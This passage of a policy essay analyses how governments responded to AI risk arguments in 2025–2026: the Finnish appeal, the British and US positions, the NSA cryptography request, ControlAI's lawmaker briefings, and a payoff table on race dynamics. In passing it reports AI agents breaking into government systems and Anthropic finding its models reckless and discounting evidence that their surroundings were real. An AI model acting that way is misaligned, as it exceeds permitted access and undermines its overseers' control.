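The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate mentioned AI in 2026, while five delegations had raised it four years earlier. The incidents can't account for all of the increase, because hundreds of millions of people had started using AI in the meantime. The Finnish appeal is better evidence of the incidents' influence, since it mentions the break-ins before the experts' warnings. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the appeal and disclosed two days later that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. If he already knew about this when he signed, his government had a concrete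 reason to support the appeal.

The British case is easier to date because Miliband announced in September that AI control would be central to Britain's G20 presidency, about two months before the attack on the pensions ministry. The attack therefore can't have caused the policy, although it gave Burnham a domestic example when he called for urgency. It also came during what Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

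The United States had seen the same break-ins, mostly by models that American companies had built, but Kratsios still rejected global rules. One reason is that people can interpret the same incident differently. Anthropic judged that its models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, which fits a warning about loss of control. But someone who thinks AI is basically safe can blame the faulty setup and ask for better testing. Incidents seem to have persuaded governments that already had the warnings in mind, and to have influenced what they asked for. The Finnish appeal, the Paris discussions and the agreement with China all deal with reporting incidents.

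American officials reacted much faster when AI threatened the government's secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private communications. The National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause that research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

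An agency whose work depends on codes asked for restraint because it had been shown a specific capability and could see what it stood to lose. It did not need a public campaign or a theory about extinction to persuade it. The request covered only one line of research in two companies, so the rest of the government could keep its policy of rapid development. Officials who reject restraint in general may still want it when a particular danger threatens their own work.

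### What briefings of legislators can show

Campaigners have made the survival argument to legislators in person. The most useful record is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), published by ControlAI, a London campaign group. In it, Leticia García Martínez describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Very few were up to date on AI or its risks. In December 2025 ControlAI reported that more than 100 parliamentarians supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

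These numbers show that politicians from several parties will sign a warning about extinction, which many people would have doubted in 2022. They do not measure how many politicians the briefings persuaded, because legislators who agree to a meeting about AI are probably more worried about it than those who ignore the invitation. Legislators were also hearing about AI from newspapers, constituents and AI companies during those months, and the campaign has no comparison group of similar legislators who were not briefed.

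The record can't show which argument persuaded politicians either. ControlAI's statement cites the extinction warning, adds that superintelligence would endanger national security, and promises that Britain can still benefit from more specialised AI. A member of parliament might sign for any of these reasons. A backbencher also risks little by supporting the statement, while a minister has to deal with the companies and the Treasury. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but Burnham's announcement in November 2026 did not include them.

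Campaigners could learn more with little extra effort by inviting a large group of legislators, choosing by lot which half to meet first, and counting signatures and parliamentary questions from both halves before meeting the rest. They could also randomly vary the opening argument. With about a hundred legislators, this test would clearly detect only a large difference, but it would still provide better evidence than a list of supporters.

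### Whether security arguments encourage a race

A government told that AI could decide the balance of power may conclude that it should develop it first. In November 2024, for example, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Warnings about the balance of power, like Baruch's warning about the atomic bomb, make a rival's success more frightening without making the rival more likely to hold back. They may also make the technology more attractive by stressing how much the winner would gain.

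Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that nobody can safely win such a race, because a national project on that scale would be hard to hide and rivals who feared it would attack it. This argument depends on rivals being able to tell how close a project is to success. Satellites can find a large data centre, but an advance in software may be invisible from outside, so a state might discover it too late or bomb a project that was years from success. They suggest placing data centres far from cities and having governments warn each other more clearly. These steps would make sabotage less likely to start a war, but relying on the threat of sabotage to keep the peace would still be dangerous.

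A better reply is that security arguments don't have to be about winning. An AI system that its own operators can't control threatens their country first. The agreement on nuclear decisions rests on this reasoning. The channel for reporting incidents, which Trump accepted in the same week that his adviser rejected global governance, probably does too. But neither agreement slowed anyone's AI programme. The objection is much stronger against officials and campaigners who describe the advantages AI would give its owner than against those who warn that it could harm its owner.

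### Moral principles that cost nothing

Hardly any government will publicly oppose human dignity or human control, so leaders can endorse both at a summit and change nothing at home, as most signatories of the Bletchley Declaration did at first. A company can do the same. A principle that everyone from the Vatican to the Chinese government supports is probably too vague to restrain any of them.

Burnham's statement that humans must always retain control over AI systems could lead to rhetorical entrapment, in which a promise that was easy to make later constrains the person who made it. His own institute told him that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and that there is no reliable evidence that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global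 action* (2026) also reports the institute's finding that those techniques have "significant limitations". Anyone who accepts both Burnham's principle and the institute's assessment has a strong reason to stop developers from building some more capable systems until the evidence improves. Burnham has not drawn that conclusion, but an opponent in Parliament could now ask him why.

Altman made himself vulnerable in a similar way when he told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that those systems can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. Regulators could hold OpenAI to that standard before its next release. But entrapment works only when speakers care what their audience thinks. It could work on a British prime minister with voters and a free press, and on a company that wants governments' trust, but it has much less effect on an administration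 that openly rejects the principle.

### When survival arguments depend on belief

Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible has no reason to make sacrifices to reduce it. Experts disagree widely about the size of the risk, so a president can find distinguished scientists on either side. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at about 5 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put it at 10 percent or more.

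The usual reply is that nobody has to think a disaster likely to insure against it. By the American government's figures, cutting CFCs was worthwhile even if there was only a 2 percent chance that the danger was real. But CFCs were cheap to replace, while stopping the most advanced AI could mean giving up a great deal. How likely a government must think the danger is to justify stopping depends on how much it would give up and whether its rivals would stop too.

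In a hypothetical example, two rival states can each gain 30 by building advanced AI. Each programme adds the same risk of a catastrophe in which each state would lose 1,000. If neither builds it, both get zero.

| Risk each programme adds | A state's gain from building, after the risk it adds | Each state's result if both build | What self-interest recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 − 10 = 20 | 30 − 20 = 10 | Build |
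| 2% | 30 − 20 = 10 | 30 − 40 = −10 | Agree with the rival to stop |
| 4% | 30 − 40 = −10 | 30 − 80 = −50 | Stop, whatever the rival does |

At 2 percent risk, each state does better by building no matter what the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had built, so they need an agreement they can check. At 4 percent, the problem resembles ozone depletion, because each state gains by stopping alone. The table leaves out the danger of falling behind a rival, which would make stopping alone harder to justify at any level of risk.

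Kratsios's and Trump's statements fit the first row. Promising them that China would also stop is unlikely to change their minds, because at that level of risk the United States does better if both countries build than if both stop. They would first need evidence that the danger is greater than they think. The Finnish appeal, with its request for verification, better suits governments in the second row, which already fear the technology but do not trust one another.
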